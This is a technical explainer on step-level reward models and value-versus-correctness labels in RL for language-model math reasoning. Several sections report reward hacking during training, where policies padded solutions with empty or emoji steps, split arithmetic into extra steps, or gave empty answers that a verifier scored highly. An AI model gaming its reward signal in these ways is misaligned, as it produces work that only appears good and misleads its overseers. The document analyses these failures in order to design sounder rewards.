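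A stricter threshold catches more of the errors that the completing model repairs, but it also rejects correct steps on hard problems, because no threshold on value can distinguish a hard problem from a wrong step. A correct step with a value of 0.3 nearly always gets a positive label if one of eight completions must succeed, but only 19% of the time if four must, and almost never if all eight must.

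A second source of labels can help distinguish correct steps from promising ones. Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge place the first error at the same step. On the 860,000 samples, this kept about 40% of the data and raised the ProcessBench score from 40.1 to 46.3. The judge's labels alone had reached 46.5 on the full set, so the filter's main advantage over the judge alone was that it needed less training data. On the three million examples, it kept half the data and raised the score from 40.2 to 66.5. The paper does not explain why filtering helped so much more at this scale.

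That result was for hard labels. With soft labels, the filtered data reached only 49.3. Once a judge has confirmed that a step is correct, a target of 0.3 trains the verifier to score it as probably wrong. For a value function, 0.3 would be the right target, so the better choice of label depends on what the verifier is for.

The team's released verifiers, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. They also beat majority voting in best-of-8, with 67.6% and 69.3%. Finding errors and ranking answers therefore do not conflict much in practice. A perfect judge of correctness is at a disadvantage only when every available solution contains an error, and removing label noise helped with both tasks. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found the Qwen verifier the strongest overall in its ProcessBench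 comparison, and concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for that test.

### What a step score is for

Zhang and colleagues argue that a step verifier should judge whether the current step is correct, but that rollout labels train it to predict whether later steps will reach the correct answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also supports correctness labels on safety grounds, because they reward a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding outcomes may teach it to exploit the answer check.

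Setlur and colleagues reject the premise. Their goal is a correct final answer, and they consider a step reward good if it helps the policy find one. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. The slip in the earlier table shows why an incorrect step might deserve a reward. Penalising the slip would also make the policy less likely to try the right method, while its advantage of +0.15 encourages that method. For the same reason, they would reward a step that makes progress even when the solution fails.

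We need to judge correctness to find where a proof fails, to decide whether a solution is fit to teach from, or to assess work that has no final answer to check. Value is the better guide for search when only the final answer matters, since a correct step can still lead to a dead end, as in the Game of 24.

Zhang and colleagues largely accept this about search. When their 72-billion-parameter verifier picked the best of eight candidates at every step, average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when an outcome verifier ranked eight finished solutions. They note that the step with the best score for correctness may not lead to the right answer. They consider value models particularly well suited to search and suggest combining them with models that score correctness.

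The disagreement is harder to resolve when a model is trained with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers and people also want to rely on its reasoning. A value-based reward would give the flawed last step in the table +0.6, and such steps are common on very hard problems. Setlur and colleagues measured only whether final answers were right, and Zhang and colleagues did not test their verifiers in reinforcement learning.

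### Labels based on relative progress

Some later methods still start from rollouts but try to make the labels follow correctness more closely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it and label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the terms used here, the ratio is

V(s′) / V(s) = 1 + A(s, a) / V(s)

so a step passes if it costs the policy no more than a fifth of its chance of success. This adjusts for the difficulty of the problem. A step that keeps the value at 0.1 passes, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 fails, although the simple rule of one success in eight would nearly always accept the latter.

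They trained verifiers on several versions of the label and tested them on ProcessBench.

| A step counts as correct if | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| any completion succeeds | 73.2 |
| the success rate falls by no more than 0.5 | 74.3 |
| the ratio is at least 0.5 | 73.5 |
| the ratio is at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| the ratio is at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

Sampling noise probably explains much of the drop at a threshold of 1.0. A restatement has a true ratio of exactly 1, so its estimated ratio falls below 1 about half the time. For problems of medium difficulty, the method samples 64 completions at each prefix. With that many completions and a value of 0.5, a restatement passes a threshold of 0.8 about 89% of the time.

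The ratio still measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct. An error that lowers a strong policy's success rate from 0.95 to 0.90 passes easily, while a valid step that the policy can't build on fails. To remove such cases, Zhao and colleagues also have a language model judge the steps, and they discard any solution where its labels differ from those based on the ratio. This removed about 51% of the solutions and left 23,000.

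Most of GenPRM's strength comes from writing out an analysis of each step and running a short program to check it before giving a verdict. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 75.2, or 80.5 when it voted over eight analyses. A verifier trained on the same data to immediately answer yes or no scored 60.0. The written analysis therefore added about 15 points, compared with two from using 0.8 instead of the simple rule.

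*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a relative-progress threshold for models that write software tests. Human checkers agreed with 404 of the 450 step labels they reviewed, or about 90%.

### Contrastive mutual information

The low-cost labels of Lee and colleagues come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible final answers. Let q be the problem, s a step, A the right answer and B₁ to B_M plausible wrong answers. The label is

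r = log [ p(A | q, s) / p(A | q) ] − (1/M) Σₘ log [ p(Bₘ | q, s) / p(Bₘ | q) ]

The first term measures how much the step raises the probability of the right answer, and the second subtracts the average change for the wrong answers. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of each wrong answer, the label is log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39. A restatement barely changes these probabilities, so its label is near zero. The team used four wrong answers per problem and averaged over four wordings of the prompt.

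The contrast with wrong answers is essential. With only the term for the right answer, the trained verifier ranked a random correct step above a random incorrect one 42% of the time, worse than chance. Adding the term for wrong answers raised this to 77%.

The team labelled 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in several ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels. PRMBench, another test of step verifiers, covers matters such as redundancy and consistency as well as errors.

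| Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of eight rollouts | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| Success rate plus change in value under a second model | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive mutual information | 34.6 | 58.8 |
| Rollouts for early steps, contrastive mutual information after that | 36.8 | 60.7 |

In best-of-N on Omni-MATH, the contrastive labels reached 15.2% and the rollout labels 13.6%. The contrastive labels also take much less compute to produce, but neither kind measures correctness. A flawed step that makes the right answer more probable still gets a high label. All four ProcessBench scores are far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, although Zhang's verifier was larger and had more training data. Lee and colleagues also chose the cut-off for each test set by its score on that set, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

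Adding a change in value to the success rate raised the ProcessBench score by nine points. On a hard problem, the value is low at every step, with or without an error, but an error that the policy can't repair makes it drop.

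## Scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success

The value after a step depends on both the step and everything written before it. A careless step in a nearly finished solution can therefore have a higher value than a clever first step on a hard problem. The advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it, so it measures only what the step contributed. The difference between value and advantage matters most in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns to maximise the sum of its rewards.

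### Adding up values

Suppose training rewards each step with the value of the prefix it produces. Under the policy that those values describe, the average value after any step is V(x), the value of the bare problem, because a prefix's value is the average value of the prefixes after the next step. Solutions with T steps therefore receive a total reward of T × V(x) on average, since the sum counts the same expected success once per step. In the running example, where V(x) = 0.4, two-step solutions would average 0.8 and ten-step solutions would average 4, although the chance of success is 0.4 either way.

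When a reward adds up a verifier's scores for each step, a policy can earn more by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus a step verifier's score after every step. The verifier was trained on hard labels made with the Math-Shepherd recipe. The model learned to write long runs of empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution earned a total of 146. Its opening steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", scored above 0.9. The junk steps near the end scored between 0.12 and 0.20, which still added to the total.

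| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus differences between clipped scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2% was measured after the first pass over the data, and accuracy fell further after that. The other trained models had five passes. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. Both repairs prevented the collapse, but even together they improved accuracy by less than a point over rewarding only correct answers.

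Using values as rewards also favours steps taken from promising prefixes. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 gets twice the reward of one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.4. Subtracting a baseline for the current prefix removes this bias from the step's own reward. But policy-gradient methods usually also credit a step with all later rewards, so the policy is still rewarded for passing through high-value prefixes on its way to the answer.

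### A two-step counterexample

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves with a small example that this can lead to the wrong policy even if every solution has the same length. In the example, the final reward is a grade rather than just right or wrong. The first step leads to prefix B or prefix C. After B, a good second step earns a final reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. After C, the good step earns 2/3 and the bad one earns 1/2. The best policy goes to B and then takes the good step.

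Now let the values come from a weak policy μ that goes to B and always takes the bad second step. Under this policy, B has value 0 and C has value 1/2. The Q-value of a second step is its final reward.

| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then good step | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, then bad step | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, then good step | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
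| C, then bad step | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to C and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1. The sum counts the 1/2 that μ would earn from C once on arrival and again as part of the final 2/3. The good step after C has an advantage of only 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so the sum of advantages counts that 1/2 once, and a policy that maximises it takes the right path.

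Re-estimating the values from the newly trained policy would correct the choice here if that policy takes the good step after B, but a policy that always goes to C gets little training on that step. Re-estimating would not stop padding, because an extra step with a positive value always adds to the sum.

### Changes in value add up to the outcome

The advantages in the table match the true rewards because of a simple cancellation. Write s_h for the prefix before step h, and let the solution have T steps. Each advantage is the next value minus the current one, and the value of the finished solution is R, so

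Σₜ₌ₕᵀ A(sₜ, aₜ) = [V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h)] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s_h)

The step scores form a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. Summed from the first step, the scores total R − V(x), which *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fixed budget of credit to distribute over the solution.

In the running example, suppose that one more step completes the solution. A correct solution that begins with *a* earns +0.2 and then +0.4, and one that begins with *b* earns −0.2 and then +0.8, so both earn 0.6 in total. A restatement earns nothing, however often the policy repeats it. A detour that lowers the chance of success and then restores it also earns nothing overall.

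The cancellation has a less welcome consequence. If training credits each step with its own advantage and all the later ones, step h gets R − V(s_h), which is just the outcome minus a baseline. To benefit from the finer signal, the gradient formula has to weight each step by its own advantage alone. Both versions have the same average, but the second is less noisy. (Advantages measured under a different policy can change the average as well, which is the subject of the next section.)

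The last value must also be the checked outcome. If a verifier with scores f supplies every value, including the one for the finished solution, the total is f(finished solution) − f(x). The policy then learns to maximise the verifier's final score and can exploit any errors in it. Errors at intermediate prefixes cancel, so they can't change which policy has the highest total reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general form of this in 1999 for a method they called potential-based reward shaping. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any function Φ of the state, as long as Φ is the same at every end point.

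Changes in estimated value over the steps of a solution often don't sum to R − V(x). Li and colleagues checked 200 solutions to MATH500 problems, using values they computed from a model's token probabilities. The gap grew with the length of the solution and was larger for wrong solutions.

The difference rule that Gao and colleagues tested rewards a step with its own score minus the next step's score. This difference is the negative of the progress made by the next step, but the rewards from step k onwards add up to the score of step k plus the reward for the answer. PPO therefore credits each step with its own value once. Subtracting the value of the previous prefix, which does not depend on the step, turns this credit into the step's advantage without changing the average gradient.

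*SHAPE* (2026) breaks the cancellation to discourage long solutions. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each segment of text, where Φ estimates how promising a prefix is and γ is smaller for longer segments. With γ = 0.95, a segment that leaves Φ unchanged lowers the reward by 0.045 when Φ = 0.9 and by 0.01 when Φ = 0.2. The penalty for padding is therefore largest when the policy is already close to a correct answer.

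### Why any policy's advantages will do

The policy that supplies the values need not be the one in training. Let π write the solutions and let μ supply the values. For each solution, the advantages under μ add up to R − V^μ(x). Averaging over the solutions that π writes gives

E_π[ Σₜ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = J(π) − J(μ)

where J is a policy's expected outcome reward. This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. It also holds when a tool or a user replies unpredictably, because the luck of the replies averages out. As an example, a policy that always begins with a and then continues like the original policy has a total advantage of 0.2 on average. Its success rate is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

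J(μ) does not depend on π, so the policy with the highest total advantage is also the one with the highest success rate. This is true for any μ, including the weak policy in the counterexample.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to a learned reward r̂ that only approximates the advantages. Three quantities determine how much the approximation can cost:

- ε is the root-mean-square error of r̂ on some distribution ν of prefixes and steps, so that E_ν[(r̂ − A^μ)²] ≤ ε².
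- C is the largest factor by which any policy could reach some prefix and step more often than ν does.
- ε_alg is how far the trained policy π̂ falls short of the highest possible total of r̂.

For solutions with H steps, the theorem is then

max J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2H√C · ε + ε_alg

The printed theorem bounds the squared error by ε, but its proof needs the bound ε² used here. The factor of 2 is there because r̂ may underrate the best policy and also overrate the one that training finds.

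This guarantee is numerically weak for language models. With ten steps, C = 100 and perfect optimisation, keeping the loss below 0.1 requires an error ε of at most 0.0005. C is probably much larger than 100, because each prefix contains the whole solution so far. If ν produces a particular solution once in a million samples and a policy could learn to write it every time, C is at least a million. The paper's main theorem, that learning from outcomes doesn't need much more data than learning from step rewards, depends on a similar ratio.

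The theorem also does not cover how quickly training finds the best policy. If μ fails from every unfinished prefix, all its values are zero until the last step, which receives all of R. The advantages of μ are then valid rewards but no more informative than the outcome.

### Comparing steps from different prefixes

Q-value and advantage rank steps from the same prefix identically, because each step's advantage is its Q-value minus the same number. The rankings can differ in beam search, which compares steps from different prefixes. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, beam search keeps two of six candidate steps, three from each of two prefixes. Ranking by Q-value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20. The values below are made up to fit those changes.

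| Prefix | Value before the step | Value after the step | Advantage | Kept by Q-value | Kept by advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| First | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes | No |
| First | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | No | No |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | No | Yes |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | No | No |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | No | No |

They argue that the Q-value mixes the merit of the step with the promise of the prefix. But if the search stops here and the policy finishes the solutions, the promise of the prefix is what matters. With one completion from each kept prefix, ranking by Q-value gives at least one correct answer 86.5% of the time, and ranking by advantage does so 85% of the time. If only one prefix could be kept, ranking by advantage would keep the one with a 0.50 chance of success and drop the one with a 0.70 chance.

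The case for advantages depends on the search continuing. V measures the chance of success if the policy samples the remaining steps, but the search will choose among them. Suppose every next step from the prefix at 0.55 leaves the value at 0.55, while half the next steps from the prefix at 0.50 lead to 0.9 and half to 0.1. A search that samples two next steps and keeps the better one reaches an average value of 0.55 from the first prefix and 0.70 from the second. However, a large recent gain is only indirect evidence that a prefix has such good continuations.

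Setlur and colleagues accept that ranking by value causes problems only on some questions, and only when the beam size is limited. They rank steps by the Q-value plus α times the advantage, rather than by the advantage alone. In the table, the step that reaches 0.50 ranks above the one that reaches 0.55 once α is above 0.2.

### Scoring a whole solution

The best way to combine a finished solution's step scores into one number depends on what the scores measure. Suppose that two solutions to the running example's problem have the following values after each step:

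| Rule | Solution 1: 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | Solution 2: 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Sum of changes from 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

If the scores are accurate values, the first solution is more likely to be correct, and only the last two rules choose it. The last score is the probability of a correct answer given the whole solution, and the earlier scores are forecasts of the same event from less information. The sum and the product count those forecasts repeatedly, and the mean averages them with the last score. The minimum is the solution's lowest chance of success at any step, which no longer matters if the solution recovered. Adding up the changes gives the last score minus V(x). V(x) is the same for all solutions to a problem, so this ranks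 them as the last score does.

If each score is instead the probability that a step is correct, taking the minimum or the product of the scores makes sense, because one wrong step invalidates a proof.

The evidence mostly supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score with rollout labels helped across several verifiers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already reported that the last score did poorly for verifiers trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. But it also found that, across verifiers, the product of the scores worked well in weighted voting and the minimum worked well in best-of-N. Real verifiers make mistakes on finished solutions, so their earlier scores may add useful information, which the earlier scores of an exact value function would not.

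Current practice does not always follow this distinction. In its best-of-N tests, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* multiplies the step scores from verifiers trained as yes-or-no classifiers, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. For OmegaPRM, whose scores estimate success rates, it uses the lowest step score, as the original papers did.

### The minimum as a training reward

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) brought the minimum of the step rewards into reinforcement learning, instead of the usual sum. They argue that models learn to exploit step verifiers because the rewards are summed. In a sample solution from their training runs, three planning steps came before six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Summing the verifier's scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, which teaches a model to plan without calculating.

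PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. To do this with existing training software, it multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1) and then adds up the results as usual. A step that scores 0.2 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores 0.8. Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its minimum score, so it doesn't increase the reward.

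With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, below the original model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum score was stable for much longer, and runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500 as runs that used answer checking alone.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five tests | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
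|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Step scores only, minimum rule | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

The mixed reward's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, which has 40 problems. On the other four tests, the three rewards give scores within a point of each other. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which makes the reported scores more likely to include chance gains.

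Training on step scores alone eventually failed even when the minimum score was used. At step 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the scores kept rising. In this kind of failure, the model gave answers such as "Thank you" or left the response empty. The verifier reads from left to right, so it scored such steps highly with no information that the response would end there. If the rewards were instead changes in value ending at the checked outcome, an empty response would receive a total of −V(x).

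PURE trained its verifier on PRM800K's correctness labels, for which the minimum is a natural choice, but it would be a poor choice for values. In the two-step counterexample, the minimum Q-value is 0 on the best path and 1/2 on the path through C, so choosing by the minimum gives the wrong path, as choosing by the sum does. Using the minimum prevents padding but still penalises a solution for passing through a prefix that some other policy handles badly.

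Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) object in *PRPO* that taking the minimum discards most of what the verifier provides, especially the higher scores. Their method keeps every score, subtracts 0.5 from each one, divides by 0.289, and adds the solution's outcome minus the average outcome of its group. Each token is weighted by the result for its own segment, without adding the scores of later segments.

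The objection is reasonable, but the experiments show little difference between the two methods. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% with PURE and 64.4% with PRPO, a difference of one problem. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with PURE and 72.0% with PRPO. PRPO was very sensitive to where it cut the solution into segments. The smaller model scored 64.4% when the cuts were made where it was most uncertain about its next token, and 2.4% when they were made at random.

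Subtracting a fixed 0.5 also assumes that the scores measure correctness, as they roughly do for the Qwen verifier that Ding and colleagues used. If the scores were values instead, a step that raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 would get a step weight of −0.69, and one that lowered it from 0.95 to 0.8 would get +1.04. The appropriate number to subtract would then be the value of the current prefix.

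### Splitting and merging steps

Dividing by the number of steps creates new ways to cheat and can still lead to padding. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier that marks each step correct or incorrect and then judges the whole solution. In one version, the share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward and the overall verdict made up the other 60%. The model learned to split simple arithmetic into more and more steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270.

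Lengthening a solution with one wrong step from 19 steps to 39 raises its share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only 0.01 to the reward. But the training method, GRPO, divides each solution's reward by the spread within its group, so when all the verdicts agree, even small differences in the share of correct steps determine which solutions it reinforces.

Another version gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and compared all the steps from a group of solutions with a shared average. A correct step in a 20-step solution then earned 0.05, while the only step in a correct one-step solution earned 1, so the model learned to put everything in a single step. The most accurate version compared gave a step credit or blame only when the step's +1 or −1 agreed with how the whole solution compared with its group. That version also needed a penalty on the number of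 steps to keep the model from splitting solutions into more steps.

These rewards used judgements of correctness, so their problems come from how they counted steps, not from confusing correctness with value. Rewarding each step by the change in value avoids both problems. If a step raises the chance of success by 0.2, splitting it into two might give +0.05 and +0.15, and merging them gives +0.2 again. But splitting makes the estimates less reliable, because smaller changes take more rollouts to detect.

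## Measuring progress under a second policy

When a policy almost never solves a problem, its own advantages are nearly useless for judging its steps. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts after a good step and never after a bad one, it takes thousands of rollouts to tell the two steps apart. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a second policy. The base policy, π, is the one they want to improve, and the prover, μ, is the one whose chance of success they track. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is trained to predict A^μ, the advantage of a step under the prover.

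### The effective reward

PAV training adds the prover's advantages to the usual objective, J(π), the base policy's expected outcome reward:

J(π) + α Σₕ E[A^μ(sₕ, aₕ)]

The weight α is positive. The base policy chooses the steps aₕ, but the prefixes sₕ come from its previous version, π′. The gradient at π = π′ is

E[ Σₕ ∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ) · (Q^π(sₕ, aₕ) + α A^μ(sₕ, aₕ)) ]

and the term in parentheses is the effective reward of a step. During training, the checked outcome of the sampled solution takes the place of Q^π. In beam search no outcome exists yet, so verifiers have to predict both parts.

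Suppose a problem is hard for the base policy, which is equally likely to begin with a or b and then succeeds 6% of the time after a and 2% after b. Its own advantages are +0.02 for a and −0.02 for b. If the prover is the best-of-4 policy, the best-of-K formula gives it success rates of 21.9% after a, 7.8% after b and 15.1% from the bare problem.

| First step | Q^π | A^π | A^μ | Effective reward with α = 1 |
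|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.06 | +0.020 | +0.069 | 0.129 |
| b | 0.02 | −0.020 | −0.073 | −0.053 |

The prover raises the difference between the two steps from 0.04 to 0.18. Unlike the base policy's own advantages, the prover's don't quite average to zero over the base policy's steps. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the offset is the same for both steps.

### The base policy as its own prover

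Setting μ = π gives an effective reward of Q^π + αA^π. Subtracting V^π(s), which does not depend on the step, turns this into (1 + α)A^π without changing the average gradient. This multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by 1 + α, as a higher learning rate would. Setlur and colleagues conclude that a base policy's own advantages add nothing to the outcome reward.

That is true of the average gradient but leaves out noise. *VinePPO* beat PPO by estimating the policy's own advantages more accurately. In their preprint, Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as the special case μ = π and argue that a separate prover should help much more. They base this on a theorem and a toy task. Both use exact or nearly exact advantages, so VinePPO has almost no noise to remove.

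In beam search, setting μ = π does change the result, because the search compares steps from different prefixes and V^π(s) no longer cancels. But if the base policy is so weak that Q^π is close to zero everywhere, A^π is too, and the search has little information for choosing between steps.

### Two conditions on a useful prover

Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it meets two conditions. First, its advantages must differ clearly between the steps the base policy takes, which rules out provers that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. Second, it must not rank those steps too differently from the base policy, or the two parts of the effective reward will conflict.

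Their Theorem 3.1 is meant to make this precise. It assumes exact values and an idealised update, called natural policy gradient, that adjusts every possible step at every prefix:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(η [A^π(s, a) + A^μ(s, a)])

Here η is a small learning rate and α is 1. For some constant C > 0 and a distribution ρ over prefixes, the theorem states that

E_ρ[V^new(s) − V^π(s)] ≥ Cη · E_ρ[ Var(A^μ) + E(A^μ A^π) ]

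The variance and the inner expectation are over the steps that π takes at s. Var(A^μ) measures how well the prover separates those steps. E(A^μ A^π) measures how well the prover's advantages align with the base policy's, and is negative if steps that are good for the prover tend to be bad for the base policy.

A remark applies the theorem to best-of-K provers. When the base policy's Q-values are of order 1/K or smaller, the best-of-K policy succeeds about K times as often. The variance of its advantages therefore grows by a factor of about K², while the alignment term changes by a factor of at most about K. In the example above, best-of-4 increases the variance 12.5 times, from 0.0004 to 0.0050. Best-of-K also keeps the base policy's ranking of steps, so its alignment term can't be negative. When the base policy nearly always succeeds, a large K shrinks the variance instead.

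Neither condition requires the prover to be stronger than the base policy. Suppose a strong base policy succeeds 95% of the time after a sound step and 90% after a flawed one, while a weaker prover succeeds 60% and 10% of the time. The weaker prover separates the two steps by 50 percentage points instead of 5. In imitation, by contrast, a weak teacher usually limits the student.

Setlur and colleagues point out a limit of their theorem. Replacing A^μ with Q^μ adds the same number to every step at a given prefix, and that number cancels when the update rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The theorem therefore can't show that advantages are better rewards than Q-values, and it applies only to the choice of prover.

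The proof also has an error that affects the first condition. When it drops a non-negative term to reach a lower bound, it reverses the sign of what remains, so the stated bound does not follow. The improvement can be worked out directly instead. For small η, the update changes the probability of a step by about

η π(a | s) · [A^π(s, a) + A^μ(s, a) − E(A^μ)]

Multiplying each change by A^π and adding them up gives the improvement from the choice made at s:

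η · [ Var(A^π) + E(A^μ A^π) ]

The variance of the base policy's advantages replaces that of the prover's. Large differences under the prover therefore help only if they agree with differences under the base policy, however small those are. In the example, the prover raises the term in brackets from 0.0004 to 0.0018, a factor of 4.5. On hard problems, the benefit of a best-of-K prover grows roughly in proportion to K, rather than to K², the rate given in the remark.

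The prover multiplies the improvement by 4.5 when the base policy's Q-values are 0.06 and 0.02, but would increase it by only about 1% if they were 0.87 and 0.83. In effect, a best-of-K prover gives more weight to problems that the base policy rarely solves. A factor of 4.5 on every problem would be no better than a higher learning rate.

### Why the choice of prover matters at all

Jia and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest total advantage under any μ also has the highest success rate, which seems to make the choice of prover irrelevant. It would be irrelevant if the prefixes in the added term came from π itself. By the performance difference lemma, that term would equal α[J(π) − J(μ)], and the whole objective would be

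(1 + α) J(π) − α J(μ)

J(μ) is a constant, so the prover would affect neither the best policy nor the average gradient. Crediting each step with the sum of its own prover advantage and all later ones gives the same result, because that sum is the outcome minus a baseline.

PAV training instead holds the visited prefixes fixed and credits each step only with its own A^μ. The gradient of the added term then leaves out how a step affects which prefixes come later, so the prover's assessment doesn't cancel. This makes the method useful on hard problems, where the prover can reward a good first step even if that step almost never leads the base policy to a correct answer. It also means a badly chosen prover can lead training to the wrong policy.

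The two-step counterexample of Jia and colleagues shows how. The best paths through B and C earn 1 and 2/3, and the weak policy μ would earn 0 and 1/2 from there. It always goes to B, so its advantage is 0 for going to B and 1/2 for going to C. Suppose the base policy has already learned the best second step in both places. The effective rewards of the first step are then

B: 1 + α × 0 = 1

C: 2/3 + α × 1/2

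For any α above 2/3, C has the higher effective reward, and training moves the policy away from the best path.

In an appendix, Setlur and colleagues describe the effective reward as potential-based reward shaping and infer that it preserves the best policy. That guarantee applies when training also credits each step with later shaping rewards, which PAV training doesn't do. In practice, the alignment condition protects the method, and the prover in this example violates it by ranking C above B even though the base policy does better after B.

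### A hidden sequence of tokens

The first experiment uses a small task in which advantages can be computed almost exactly, so errors in a learned verifier don't affect the results. A small neural network writes sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. It gets a reward of 1 if the sequence contains a hidden run of five tokens, such as 3 6 0 3 5, and 0 otherwise. The prover is a simple rule that gives extra weight to the next token in the hidden run when the latest tokens match the beginning of the run. The extra weight increases with the prover's strength, which can be adjusted.

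The network initially imitated a policy of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10 and α = 1, it reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone took more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers seldom completed the run even from a good start, and stronger ones completed it about equally often from any prefix, so the advantages were close to zero in both cases.

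The prover also helped the network find partial solutions. After 100 iterations, the chance that at least one of N samples was correct grew five times as fast with N as under outcome training. A network trained only on outcomes gets no reward for writing only the first three tokens of the run, whereas the prover's chance of success rises with each correct token.

### Beam search with Gemma models

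Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH dataset and used each as a base policy, with its best-of-4 version as the prover. Their beam search sampled three next steps from every prefix, ranked the results by effective reward, and used an outcome verifier to choose among the finished solutions. After tests on held-out problems, they set α to 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest.

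A best-of-K prover needs no rollouts of its own. According to the preprint, one verifier predicts Q^π, and the best-of-K formula converts its predictions into Q^μ. The search therefore gets no information from a second model. It only reweights the same estimates, together with the estimate for the previous prefix.

Suppose one step raises the base policy's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20, and a step from another prefix leaves it at 0.27. With α = 0.5, the scores are as follows.

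| Prover | Step from 0.10 to 0.20 | Step that stays at 0.27 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Q^π only) | 0.20 | 0.27 | Second |
| Base policy | 0.25 | 0.27 | Second |
| Best-of-2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | First |
| Best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.27 | First |
| Best-of-32 | 0.22 | 0.27 | Second |

The experiments followed a similar pattern. With the 2B model as the base policy, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2, 8, 16 or 32 at every beam size.

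The main baseline is best-of-N with an outcome verifier. The compute saving is the computation best-of-128 uses divided by the computation the search needs to reach the same accuracy. Both the preprint and the version published at ICLR 2025 report this ratio inconsistently.

| Base policy | Accuracy gain | Compute saving in the figure | Compute saving in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10 points | 5 times | 10 times |
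| Gemma 9B | 10 points | 2 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 27B | 8 points | 1.5 times | 5 times |

The abstract and conclusion give the smaller range, 1.5 to 5 times. According to the text, the larger numbers already account for sampling three candidates per step. But dividing them by three gives 3.3, 3.3 and 1.7, which are closer to the figure, so the larger numbers may not account for the extra sampling. The smaller range is safer to quote.

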